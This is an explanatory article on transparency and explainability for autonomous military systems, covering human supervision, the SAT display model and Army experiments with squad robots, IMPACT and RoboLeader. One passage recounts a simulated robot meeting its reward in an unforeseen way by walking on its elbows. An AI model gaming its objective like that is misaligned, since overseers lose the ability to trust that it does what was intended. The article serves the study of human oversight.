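# Transparency and explainability requirements for autonomous military systems

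## Autonomous military systems and the people who must understand them

An autonomous military system is a machine that carries out some of its functions without further human input once someone has switched it on. Armed forces use such machines as weapons, for example to shoot down incoming missiles, and also to carry supplies, find explosives, scout ahead and recommend targets. Transparency and explainability requirements are demands that people be able to understand what these machines do. They appear in military policy, engineering standards and international talks. Understanding a machine can mean seeing its state and plans while it runs, getting reasons for a decision, predicting what it will do, or reconstructing afterwards what happened.

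Suppose a ground robot is carrying an infantry squad's equipment along a route the squad chose before setting out. Halfway along, it turns off the track toward a line of trees. The soldier supervising it has a tablet and a few seconds to decide whether to call it back. The robot's software may have switched from keeping pace to finding cover because shooting started nearby, the track ahead may be rough enough to overheat the motors, or the software may have mistaken a shadow for a ditch. Calling the robot back would send the equipment into the hazard if the detour is sound, but letting it continue may lose the equipment if the detour is a mistake. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes the Autonomous Squad Member, a US Army project concerned with this kind of situation, and a three-level scheme (the SAT model) for what the soldier's display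 should show.

### The machines and the human part in them

The squad robot is at the mild end of a wide range. Chen and colleagues also described IMPACT, a prototype control station from which one operator would direct several uncrewed vehicles at once. The operator calls a "play", a ready-made manoeuvre, and the software works out which vehicle goes where. Air defence systems track incoming missiles and aircraft and can fire on them within seconds. Decision-support systems recommend or rank options, including targets, and a human decides. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) notes the alarm that followed press reports of Israeli forces using such software to generate targets in Gaza; Israel says it does not use AI to select targets without human involvement. At the far end are weapons that identify, select and attack a target without human intervention in those tasks. Diplomats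 in the Geneva talks call these lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Whoever activates one may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as A News explained in November 2026.

The number of autonomous weapons depends on how they are defined. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting. Only 49 could select and attack targets by themselves. Another 50 recognised targets for a human, who then decided whether to attack. The survey was incomplete even in 2017 and is now old, but its proportions show that "autonomy in targeting" often means advising a human operator.

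Military writers describe a human as in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop starts each action, as when a drone pilot fires a missile or an officer approves one target from a list. A human on the loop monitors a machine that acts unless someone stops it. The human is out of the loop when nobody is watching, either because the radio link has dropped or because the design never included a supervisor. One machine can combine these arrangements. An armed drone, for example, may fly itself while a remote operator controls the targeting. The terms are therefore more informative when applied to a single function, such as navigating or firing, than to a whole machine.

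Monitoring is the arrangement that depends most on understanding. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes how the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. The displays were confusing and at times wrong, and the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. A psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

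### Who needs to understand, and what

The soldier with the tablet is one of several people with a stake in the robot's behaviour, and they ask different questions at different times.

| Who | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, who supervises or directs the system | During the mission, often within seconds | What the machine is doing, what it will do next, whether to step in |
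| Commander, who decides to use it | Before the mission | What effects to expect in this place and period, and how far they could spread |
| Tester | Before deployment and after each change | How often the system fails, in which conditions, and from what cause |
| Legal reviewer | Before the force adopts it | Whether soldiers can use it within international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict |
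| Investigator | After an incident | What data, settings, inputs and human decisions led to the outcome |

Different people need different explanations of an autonomous military system. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) points out that in an emergency, a full explanation may use up the time someone needs to avert the danger. An investigator with six months to work, however, wants the full explanation. Marijan asks whether a commander has to know how each node of an AI system connects to the others. That knowledge seems of little use to a commander, but a commander does need some understanding of the consequences of using the system. According to the ICRC, people who cannot foresee the effects of activating a weapon will struggle to meet their legal duties in an attack.

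The matter is less settled for the legal reviewer. IHL requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and combatants, and the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. A reviewer who cares only about results could say yes if the trials were good enough, but one who thinks that distinction is a judgement someone must be able to defend would say no.

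### Five properties that come apart

The Army researchers use "transparency" to mean how well an interface lets an operator understand the machine's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. An explanation is an account, for a particular person, of why a system produced a particular output or action. A system is explainable if people can get such accounts of its outputs and actions.

Luckcuck and colleagues work through a case very like the squad robot's. A rover inspecting a nuclear waste store is driving from Waypoint A to Waypoint B when it diverts to Waypoint C, and the operator asks why. In the proposed design, the software can answer that the sensors indicate an obstacle between A and B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to some forbidden spot. The software would then test the instruction internally, without moving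 the rover, and report which rule blocks it. It can give these answers because the high-level decisions run on explicit statements (beliefs about the surroundings, goals, and plans that a person wrote beforehand) and the system records which belief triggered which plan. Luckcuck and colleagues offered the design as a template and had not yet built it.

The answer about the obstacle reports only the system's belief that there is one. If an image-recognition component has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, the explanation reports the decision correctly but doesn't reveal the mistake. This is a good reason to show the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle, as they also suggest. An explanation can also misreport the decision itself. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output, rather than just sounding plausible.

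Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do in given circumstances and what effects it will have. Reliability is how consistently it performs as intended in the conditions for which its owners approved it. The ICRC illustrates the difference with the anti-personnel landmine. A mine that goes off every time something heavy enough presses on it is reliable and easy to explain, but whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when. The ICRC therefore distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, knowing how a device works, from predictability in the broad sense, knowing what will result from using it. Like the mine, a loitering weapon that circles until it detects a certain type of radar, then dives on it, can be reliable but predictable only in the narrow sense. Its user knows what kind of signal triggers it, but not which radar it will strike or whether civilians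 will be nearby.

A neural network can be reliable but hard to understand. One that has classified vehicles correctly through months of desert trials is reliable in that desert, but its developers may be unable to tell which features of the images it uses. Its record there is also weak evidence of how well it would perform in snow.

Finally, traceability is the ability to reconstruct the data, design choices, inputs and steps that led to an output. A robot that logs every sensor reading but shows its operator a blank screen is traceable but not transparent.

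Writers on the subject draw these boundaries differently. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, separates predictability, the demand that military AI do what people expect, from understandability, the demand that it do so for intelligible reasons. *Mystery Machines*, the press release for that study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), acknowledged that both terms remained ambiguous in the debate. Marijan uses transparency as an umbrella term for explainability, predictability and reliability. Puscas distinguishes transparency, which gives people understanding while the system acts, from explainability, which helps them understand its actions afterwards.

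*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) still finds no universally applicable definition of an explainable system and compares the rival candidates. A strict definition requires an explanation to make any member of the target group understand the matter, while a looser one requires only that it contribute to understanding. A display that leaves one competent operator puzzled fails the strict definition, but almost any relevant readout meets the looser one. The paper first proposes a version of the looser definition, in which an explanation is a piece of information *I* that contributes to a representative *R* of a target group *G* understanding a matter *X*, in a context *C* and with a goal *θ*. The explanation may come before, during or after the event, which contradicts Puscas's division. The paper then tightens this definition by requiring the information to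 be provably correct and the gain in understanding to be measurable. Few accounts of a neural network's output could meet those requirements. Even under the looser definition, a rule that a weapon be "explainable" is incomplete until it specifies who must understand what, and on what occasion.

### Why learned models are opaque

Many air defence systems follow rules written by a programmer, such as firing if an object's speed and path fall within set ranges. Anyone with the source code can see why the system fired. Machine learning produces no such rule. The developers choose a general structure and supply examples, such as thousands of pictures labelled "tank" or "truck". A training procedure compares the model's answers with the labels and gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model until the two mostly agree. A deep neural network, the usual choice for images, holds millions of these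 numbers or more in successive layers, and each answer depends on a great many of them acting together. An engineer can print out every number, but hardly any of them, taken alone, stands for something a person would recognise, such as a turret. Such a model is called a black box because an engineer can't easily tell from the numbers whether it relies on, say, the shape of a gun barrel or the mud that the tanks in the training pictures were standing in.

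A system trained by trial and error can also meet its goal in a way its developers did not foresee. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot whose developers rewarded it for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. It flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, with no foot contact.

*Algorithmic fog of war* explains that armed forces don't keep to readable rules because the incentives to automate push AI towards complex tasks in changing, unstructured surroundings, where opaque models are the ones that work. For example, nobody can write down a rule for what a half-hidden vehicle looks like at dusk. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticizes existing treaties and principles for not distinguishing AI-powered weapons from older autonomous ones, although AI-powered weapons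 may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions.

### Awareness and trust

Military systems could be opaque to their operators before machine learning, and readable code does not prevent this. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes used its Aegis combat system to shoot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Puscas puts much of the blame on the overly complex display, which gave the crew the false impression that the aircraft was descending towards them. The crew also trusted Aegis too much to challenge its identification of the airliner as a fighter.

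The crew lacked situation awareness. The standard account, by human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. For the soldier with the robot, perception is noticing on the tablet that the robot has left the track, comprehension is understanding that it is heading for cover because of the gunfire, and projection is expecting it to stop at the trees and wait. Each level depends on the one before it, so misreading height or direction, as happened on the Vincennes, distorts the judgement of intent and then the forecast.

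Monitoring erodes this awareness because people cannot stay attentive to a process that rarely requires them to act. Puscas reports an expert's description of command centres where nothing happens for a long time, and when something does, operators struggle to make sense of it even with a good interface. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over. As the squad robot gets better at choosing detours, the soldier therefore becomes less likely to notice a bad one.

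Operators can trust an automated system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It causes errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because no alert sounded, and errors of commission, where the operator follows the machine despite signs that it is wrong. The opposite failure is disuse, where an operator overrides correct advice after too many false alarms. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is, so that people accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones.

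Chen and colleagues state that better transparency should not be expected to raise trust in every case. If the robot is poor at judging terrain, a good display should make the soldier trust the robot less. Survey responses showing that soldiers trust the robot more are therefore weak evidence that a display works. Better evidence is how often soldiers let the robot take good detours and call it back from bad ones.

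## Showing an operator what a machine is doing, why, and what it expects

A soldier looks at a squad robot's small portable display for a second or two at a time, so the display's designers have to choose what to show. The US Army Research Laboratory guides that choice with the three-level Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues set out in 2014. They use "agent" to mean a robot or a piece of software that pursues goals and reacts to its surroundings. Because they define transparency as a quality of the interface, a new display can make a robot more transparent without any change to the software that steers it.

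### Three levels of information

Level 1 of the model is the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes to take. Level 2 is the reasoning behind that action. It includes the constraints the software considered, such as a weak battery, and the affordances, or helpful features of the surroundings, such as an open line of sight. Level 3 is what the software predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain the prediction is. In *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Chen (2021) later recast the levels as an operator's questions about what the agent is trying to achieve, why, and what will probably happen next.

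The SAT levels follow Endsley's account of situation awareness. Level 1 information helps the operator perceive what the agent is doing, level 2 helps them comprehend it, and level 3 helps them project what comes next. But the SAT model describes what a screen provides, whereas Endsley describes a person's mental state. Endsley's levels also build on one another, while Chen and colleagues treat the SAT levels as separate aspects and don't think every situation requires all of them. They suggest that an operator in an emergency may manage without the reasons if given the proposed action and its projected outcome.

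The model also draws on a way of building software agents out of beliefs about their surroundings, desires they could pursue, and intentions, which are the desires they have committed to pursuing. A display can report these items because the agent already contains them. Researchers who study trust in automation advise that operators should see a system's purpose, process and performance, along with the history of each, in a simplified graphic form.

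Uncertainty is the hardest item to display. Chen and colleagues placed it in level 3, but later experiments treated it as a separate addition, because a screen can show a prediction with or without showing how uncertain it is. People read probabilities badly. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change written as odds, from 19 to 1 up to 99 to 1, looks fivefold. People also tend to gamble when they are told about possible losses they could avoid, and to play safe when the same odds are described as chances of success. Chen and colleagues therefore favour ranges and graphics over bare percentages, and they advise showing outcomes as chances of mission success. Following this advice may nudge the operator towards caution as well as inform them.

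Every added item also takes time to read, so the researchers expected fuller displays to increase the operator's workload. Software can offset some of that work by calculating figures, such as the chance of success, that the operator would otherwise work out mentally.

Chen and colleagues also explained how to tell whether a display works, using four terms from signal detection theory, a method for scoring yes-or-no judgements. Accepting a correct plan is a hit and rejecting one is a miss. Accepting a wrong plan is a false alarm and rejecting one is a correct rejection. They added another error, in which the operator rightly overrides a wrong plan but replaces it with another wrong one. A good display should raise both hits and correct rejections, while one that only makes operators more willing to accept plans will raise hits and false alarms.

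### The Autonomous Squad Member

The Autonomous Squad Member was a robotic mule meant to carry supplies for soldiers on foot and drive itself to a rally point. It was one of seven projects the Department of Defense funded through the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes how the robot's software decided what to do. The software combined information about the surroundings, the results of the robot's past actions, its remaining resources and its estimate of what the soldiers were doing. It used this information to rank competing goals, such as completing the mission now or preserving the ability to do later ones. It then selected an action (drive on, go round an obstacle, seek cover) and predicted what resources that action would use.

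Chen and colleagues describe an early version of the display that laid three kinds of icon over a satellite map of possible routes. A "needs" icon showed that the software lacked a piece of information and that the operator should confirm it. A blue one with a radio mast, for example, meant that information about signal strength was missing. A hazard icon marked something that could harm the robot, and an affordance icon marked something that could help it. The "needs" icons are unusual because they show the operator what information the robot lacks. Without them, an operator could mistake an unmarked area for a safe one when the robot has no data about it.

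The later display added an "at a glance" module in the upper left corner, with user-tested icons for the robot's current plan, the motive behind it and the predicted result. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), an Australian defence review, explains that red blocks beside the result icon showed the robot's predicted resource use, with one block for low, two for moderate and three for severe. A solid block followed by a semi-opaque one meant that low use was certain and moderate use was possible. On the map, a hazard whose location was uncertain had a larger, fainter patch around it.

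### One change of route on the screen

Suppose the robot is following a track to the rally point. Its data mark a stretch of the track as rough enough to overheat the motors, and the software chooses a longer route beside a line of trees. The real display used icons, but in words the screen would say something like this:

| Information | What the screen would say |
|---|---|
| Level 1: state and plan | Goal: rally point. Leaving the track for the tree line. Battery good, motors warm. Squad moving forward. |
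| Level 2: reasons | Main motive: save resources. Hazard: rough ground on the track, motors may overheat. |
| Level 3: projected outcome | Arrival six minutes late. Battery use low. |
| Uncertainty | Battery use may be moderate. Rough ground lies somewhere within the shaded area. |

From the level 1 line alone, the soldier can see that the robot is still heading for the right place and check whether it has correctly identified what the squad is doing. If the screen shows "squad moving forward" while everyone is lying flat under fire, the robot has misread the situation, and its plan is probably based on that mistake. But the line doesn't show whether the detour is sensible.

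The level 2 line lets the soldier use knowledge that the robot lacks, perhaps that another squad drove over the same stretch that morning and found it firm. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues use a similar case to illustrate how seeing a machine's reasoning can help people calibrate their trust in it. A plan may rest on three constraints, and a human with an intelligence report may know that one of them no longer matters. If the display leaves out the constraints, the human can't tell that the plan still relies on that one.

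The projected outcome shows how long the detour is expected to delay the robot. Six minutes may be trivial if the robot is carrying tents, but not if it is carrying ammunition that the squad needs on arrival. The uncertainty line shows how far to rely on the forecast. If shooting starts, the soldier may have time to read only the plan and the arrival time, the pairing Chen and colleagues proposed for emergencies.

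### Information flowing back to the machine

The 2014 model covers only what the machine shows the human, so the soldier who knows that the ground is firm has no way to tell the robot. In 2018, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues revised it into the dynamic SAT model, in which information flows both ways. The human can change the plan, question the reasoning or correct a prediction at any time. The machine also needs information about the human's intent and constraints, and both need to know who is responsible for which tasks. The squad robot's display was already a first step, since it showed the robot's estimate of what the soldiers were doing. The researchers planned to add controls that would let a soldier, for example, change the priority of a constraint.

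The revision is "dynamic" because plans, reasons and predictions keep changing one another. The 2018 paper illustrates this with a vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. On the way to the tree, it meets an obstruction. It plans a route to the sign that avoids the obstruction and predicts that it will arrive, but it gets stuck in mud. Because the vehicle is not where the software predicted it would be, the software adopts a new goal of getting out of the mud. The new goal changes which constraints matter and what the software predicts next. An operator who last looked at the display before the vehicle got stuck would know only the old plan.

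Two-way communication requires the machine to understand what the human tells it, and it takes up some of the human's attention. Lakhmani (2019), in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, noted that the revised model was untested and tested part of it in an experiment. Participants worked with a simulated robot on a task resembling a cordon-and-search, in which soldiers seal off an area and search it. In some conditions the robot only gave information, and in others it also asked the participant for information. The display always covered the robot's own decision-making, and in some conditions it also covered the robot's prediction of the participant's decision-making.

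Participants found the robot that asked questions more animate, likeable and intelligent, but they did worse at their own task when working with it, missing more targets. Answering the robot also reduced the number of correct identifications, but only when the display covered the robot's decision-making alone. Lakhmani did not compare displays with and without controls for changing the robot's priorities, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit of a soldier's corrections would outweigh the attention they take.

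### The first squad-robot experiment

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested an early display on 45 college students in three groups of 15. During a session of about two hours, each student watched a small vehicle icon move along a fixed path through six scenarios and answered questions about it.

The first group saw only the status of the robot's four resources (perception, battery, mechanical condition and communication), each shown in green, yellow or red. The second group also saw coloured zones marking good and bad terrain and communications, and places where the enemy might shell the robot or friendly units could give it fire support. These zones showed why the robot's resources changed. The third group saw all of this plus the predicted state of the resources at the end of the route, with the zones drawn more faintly where the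 information was uncertain.

| Average result | Status only | Status and reasons | Status, reasons, predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which resources are currently green?" | 92% correct | 86% | 87% |
| "What type of hazard did the ASM last go through?" | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| "Why were the resources reduced?" | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before and after (scale of 11 to 77) | 54.6, then 52.7 | 57.2, then 60.7 | 61.5, then 60.1 |
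| Overall workload | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

The status-only group had no zones on its screen, so the large gaps in the second and third rows are not strong evidence for transparency. The correct answer for these students was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues judged this unfair and dropped such questions when they compared all three groups. On the four questions they kept, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. The groups differed in a combined test across those questions (p = 0.014), but not in follow-up comparisons on single questions. The reasons group and the full-display group did not differ either (p = 0.978).

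That last result is weak evidence about predictions, because none of the eight questions asked directly about the robot's state at the end of the route, which the extra icons showed. The students in the third group also seem to have ignored those icons. When asked which parts of the display they had used or found useful, twelve of the fifteen named the current status icon, three named the zones, and nobody named the predicted status or the uncertainty markings. In the second group, eleven had named the zones. The additional material may have led people to fall back on the simplest item on the screen.

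Trust rose only in the reasons group. The overall pattern was only just significant (p = 0.045), no pair of groups differed reliably, and a second trust questionnaire showed no such pattern. The result is also harder to interpret because the full-display group began with higher trust than the reasons group, and the two ended within a point of each other. Workload did not differ between displays. Boyce and colleagues said that, with 15 people in each group, the results were better treated as a pilot.

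### Later displays

The next experiment tested the effects of predictions and uncertainty separately, whereas the 2015 display had added both at once. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) compared four displays: plans alone, plans with reasons, plans and reasons with predicted outcomes, and all of these with uncertainty. Participants followed the robot and a simulated squad along a route with obstacles. After the robot reacted to each obstacle, the experimenters asked questions about it. Participants also had to spot a target object in the scene. Trust and awareness were highest once the display included predicted outcomes. Bhaskara reports that adding uncertainty did not improve awareness further. Workload was the same across all four displays.

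Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, repeated the comparison with 60 participants, who watched for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of the robot. Each participant used all four displays, in varying order. This makes differences easier to detect than in the 2015 design, because each person's scores can be compared across displays. However, participants could also notice that some displays showed more information than others, which may have affected their trust ratings.

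Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that participants were better at saying why the robot had acted and what state it would be in later when the display included predictions than when it showed only plans and reasons. Their knowledge of its current state did not differ between displays. Trust was higher with predictions than with plans alone or with plans and reasons. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve awareness further, and trust fell slightly, though not significantly. Neither workload nor usability ratings changed.

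The effects were modest. Eta squared, the share of the variation in scores associated with the choice of display, was 0.061 and 0.066 for awareness and 0.097 for trust. More than nine tenths of the variation in awareness therefore came from something else, such as differences between people. The gain in comprehension is odd if each SAT level supports the matching level in Endsley's account. Predictions should have helped people project, but they also helped people understand the robot's reasons. Perhaps it is easier to see why a robot is saving its battery when the screen shows how little will be left.

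### When the robot makes mistakes

These experiments measured how well people followed the robot as the display showed more information, but did not establish what the extra information does when the robot is often wrong. *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) compared two levels of transparency and two levels of reliability, and each participant experienced all four combinations. Participants monitored a simulated squad and its robot crossing a training area while also looking out for targets.

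Neither transparency nor reliability affected how well participants detected targets, how hard they found the work, or how aware they were of the situation, but reliability did affect trust. Mistakes had a strong and lasting effect on how reliable participants expected the robot to be, and made them less confident in their estimates of its reliability. The U.S. Army's press release about the study, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, reports that people lost confidence after an error even when the robot showed its reasoning.

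Calibrated trust requires people to trust a robot less when it makes mistakes. Participants also became unsure of their own estimates, which is more troubling because a soldier has to rely on such an estimate when deciding whether to call the robot back. A display showing where the robot was weak could in principle have made participants surer of those estimates. Trust would also be poorly calibrated if, after the errors, it stayed low on ground where the robot performs well.

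The null result for awareness conflicts with the 2016 and 2017 experiments. Wright and colleagues compared two levels of transparency, while the earlier experiments compared four displays, so the difference between the least and most detailed displays may have been smaller in their study. The earlier gains may also fail to replicate, as small effects often do. The experiments agree more closely on workload, which never rose measurably with a more detailed display. This is mildly encouraging for designers, although a soldier under fire has less attention to spare than someone seated at a computer.

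*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reported that task performance was consistently better with more transparency, both for the squad robot and for IMPACT, the multi-vehicle control station. This overstates the squad robot results. Transparency improved answers to questions about the robot, but Wright's team, who also scored a separate task, found no improvement in it. In 2021 Chen still reported better operator performance across SAT research as a whole, but added that reliability may affect trust more than transparency does, and that showing uncertainty has inconsistent effects.

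### What the participants could not do

Participants in the squad-robot experiments did not decide whether to accept the robot's plan. They watched, answered questions and filled in questionnaires. Researchers therefore could not count the hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections that Chen and colleagues had proposed for judging a display. A participant who knew that the robot was detouring to save its battery, and how much charge would be left, might still have let it take a bad detour. In experiments with IMPACT and with RoboLeader, an agent that recommends route changes for a convoy, participants did have to accept or reject a machine's advice.

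Every experiment ran in simulation, and the 2015 participants were students, paid $15 an hour, for whom a wrong answer had no consequences. Infantry soldiers know how much cover a tree line gives under fire, so they might need fewer reasons on the screen and might recognize a bad reason sooner.

The information behind the icons was unusually easy to obtain. In the 2015 experiment, the experimenters fixed the vehicle's path and chose what the icons showed. The software planned for the robot had explicit goals and motives, so a designer could connect the top-ranked motive to an icon. None of these experiments used a display that explained a learned model. A neural network that steers a robot directly from camera images may contain no item labelled "save resources", so somebody would first have to work out what had driven its output. Chen lists generating such explanations in real time, and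 designing displays for systems that keep learning after deployment, among the unsolved problems. The squad-robot experiments are evidence about how people use reasons once a designer has them, but not about how to obtain those reasons from a learned model.

### Reporting a state and justifying a decision

Even with explicit goals, the motive icon shows only which motive currently outranks the others in the robot's software. In the 2017 experiment, this differed little from level 1 information. As Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe it, the simplest display already showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, and the next one added the top motive behind its plans. A soldier can see from both items what is driving the robot, but neither gives grounds for thinking that the robot ought to act on it.

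Suppose the robot turns towards the trees and the icon correctly shows that it is saving its battery. The decision is still bad if a wounded soldier farther up the track is waiting for the medical kit the robot is carrying. The robot might also leave the track because it has mistaken a shadow for a ditch, just before mortar fire hits the track. The detour turns out well, but the reason on the screen doesn't justify it.

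To justify the detour, someone would have to compare it with the routes the robot rejected and defend the weight the software gave to time, battery and safety. The SAT model covers part of this, since Chen and colleagues say a level 2 display can show trade-offs between alternatives. The squad robot's "at a glance" module showed the leading motive, and the soldier had to judge whether it should take priority.

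## Experiments on whether transparency helps operators judge a machine's advice

When an operator has to accept or reject a machine's plan, researchers can check the decision against the right answer. A useful display helps operators accept more of the correct plans and reject more of the wrong ones, without taking more time and effort than they can spare. Higher trust alone does not show that a display is useful, because operators can trust a machine more and make worse decisions.

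### Scoring acceptances and rejections

A hypothetical operator receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Each recommends one of two plans, so rejecting a wrong recommendation means choosing the right plan. With a plain display, the operator accepts 95% of the right recommendations and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. With a better display, the operator accepts 93% of the right ones and rejects 65% of the wrong ones.

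| Hypothetical: 80 of 100 recommendations are right | Machine alone | Operator, plain display | Operator, better display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 80 | 76 | 74.4 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| Correct outcomes | 80 | 84 | 87.4 |

With the better display, the operator rejects five more bad plans, but also one or two more good ones. The operator therefore agrees with the machine less often, about 81 times instead of 88, so the display would seem to have failed if it were judged by how readily people followed the advice.

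Researchers often summarise such results with two measures from signal detection theory. Both use *H*, the share of right recommendations the operator accepts, and *F*, the share of wrong ones accepted. The function *z* converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64). Sensitivity, d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), measures how well the operator tells right advice from wrong. Bias, c = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], measures the operator's general tendency to accept or reject advice, and a negative value means a tendency to accept it. The better display raises the hypothetical operator's d′ from 1.39 to 1.86 and moves c from −0.95 to −0.55, closer to neutral.

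Sensitivity can also rise when the operator catches no more errors than before. If a display raised acceptance of right advice from 95% to 97% and left rejection of wrong advice at 40%, d′ would rise to 1.63. The operator would make better decisions overall but would still accept 12 of the 20 wrong plans. For a system that recommends targets, those 12 matter most, so the two rates need to be reported separately.

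### Choosing plans for several vehicles

In experiments with IMPACT, a control station for multiple vehicles, participants had to decide whether to accept a machine's advice. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), they carried out missions by giving orders to a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a preferred plan and a backup. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of transparency in each block.

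The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions in every block, so anyone who always followed it would have been right 62.5% of the time. It made errors because its calculations left out information such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted. As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found it more usable. Their response times did not rise, and neither did their workload, whether measured by questionnaire or by objective indicators.

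The lack of any drawback was unusual. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier experiment by Helldin's team, in which participants classified targets with the help of an automated classifier. When given information about the accuracy and uncertainty of the sensors, participants classified targets better but took longer and found the work harder.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes a later IMPACT experiment in which participants defended a base with a team of uncrewed vehicles. The first display showed a map with the vehicles' positions and proposed routes. The second added an explanation of the agent's reasoning, and the third added the uncertainties in its plans. With the more transparent displays, participants performed better and had better calibrated trust, and they did not report significantly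 more workload. However, they responded more slowly, probably because they had more to read.

Showing uncertainty seems to improve operators' decisions but not their opinion of the display. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016) found that performance improved when the display portrayed uncertainty, although usability ratings appeared to fall. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) also reported possible harm to trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further. A designer who chose between displays based on operators' preferences might therefore drop the uncertainty markings, even where they improved decisions.

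IMPACT tested transparency under favorable conditions. The participants had information that the agent had not used, and they could see from a display of its reasoning that a plan did not follow the commander's wishes. They also had reason to check, since more than a third of the agent's preferred plans were wrong. An operator with no information beyond the machine's would have to find a flaw in its calculations instead.

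### More reasoning and more complacency

Experiments with RoboLeader, the convoy agent, produced less encouraging results. In earlier work, people tended to accept its advice uncritically when it was highly autonomous. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested whether access to its reasons would make people more critical. They ran two experiments, each with 60 people, mostly students, in three groups of 20.

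Each participant guided a crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot through a simulated town on three missions of about half an hour. Icons on a map marked possible dangers along the planned route, and messages from a commander said whether each danger was real or had passed. RoboLeader recommended a detour six times per mission and was wrong twice. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for hostile figures and answer the commander's questions during the missions. The researchers dismissed three people from the first experiment and two from the second for falling asleep.

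The first group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a detour. The second also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the reason and how many hours earlier the information had arrived. The researchers added the time to make participants think about the quality of the information, but it did not indicate how confident RoboLeader was.

In the first experiment, the map showed dangers on the current route but nothing about the detour. In the second, it showed dangers on both routes, and RoboLeader gave longer reasons that listed each danger and how much weight it carried.

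| Average per participant | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: dangers shown on current route only** | | | |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust (scale of 12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
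| Decision time | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
| **Experiment 2: dangers shown on both routes** | | | |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Trust (scale of 12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Decision time | 10.9 s | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |

In the first experiment, participants who saw reasons for the recommendations accepted about a fifth of the wrong ones, while those who saw no reasons accepted more than half (p = 0.001). Seeing reasons did not lead participants to wrongly reject significantly more good advice. Eight people accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of them had seen no reasons.

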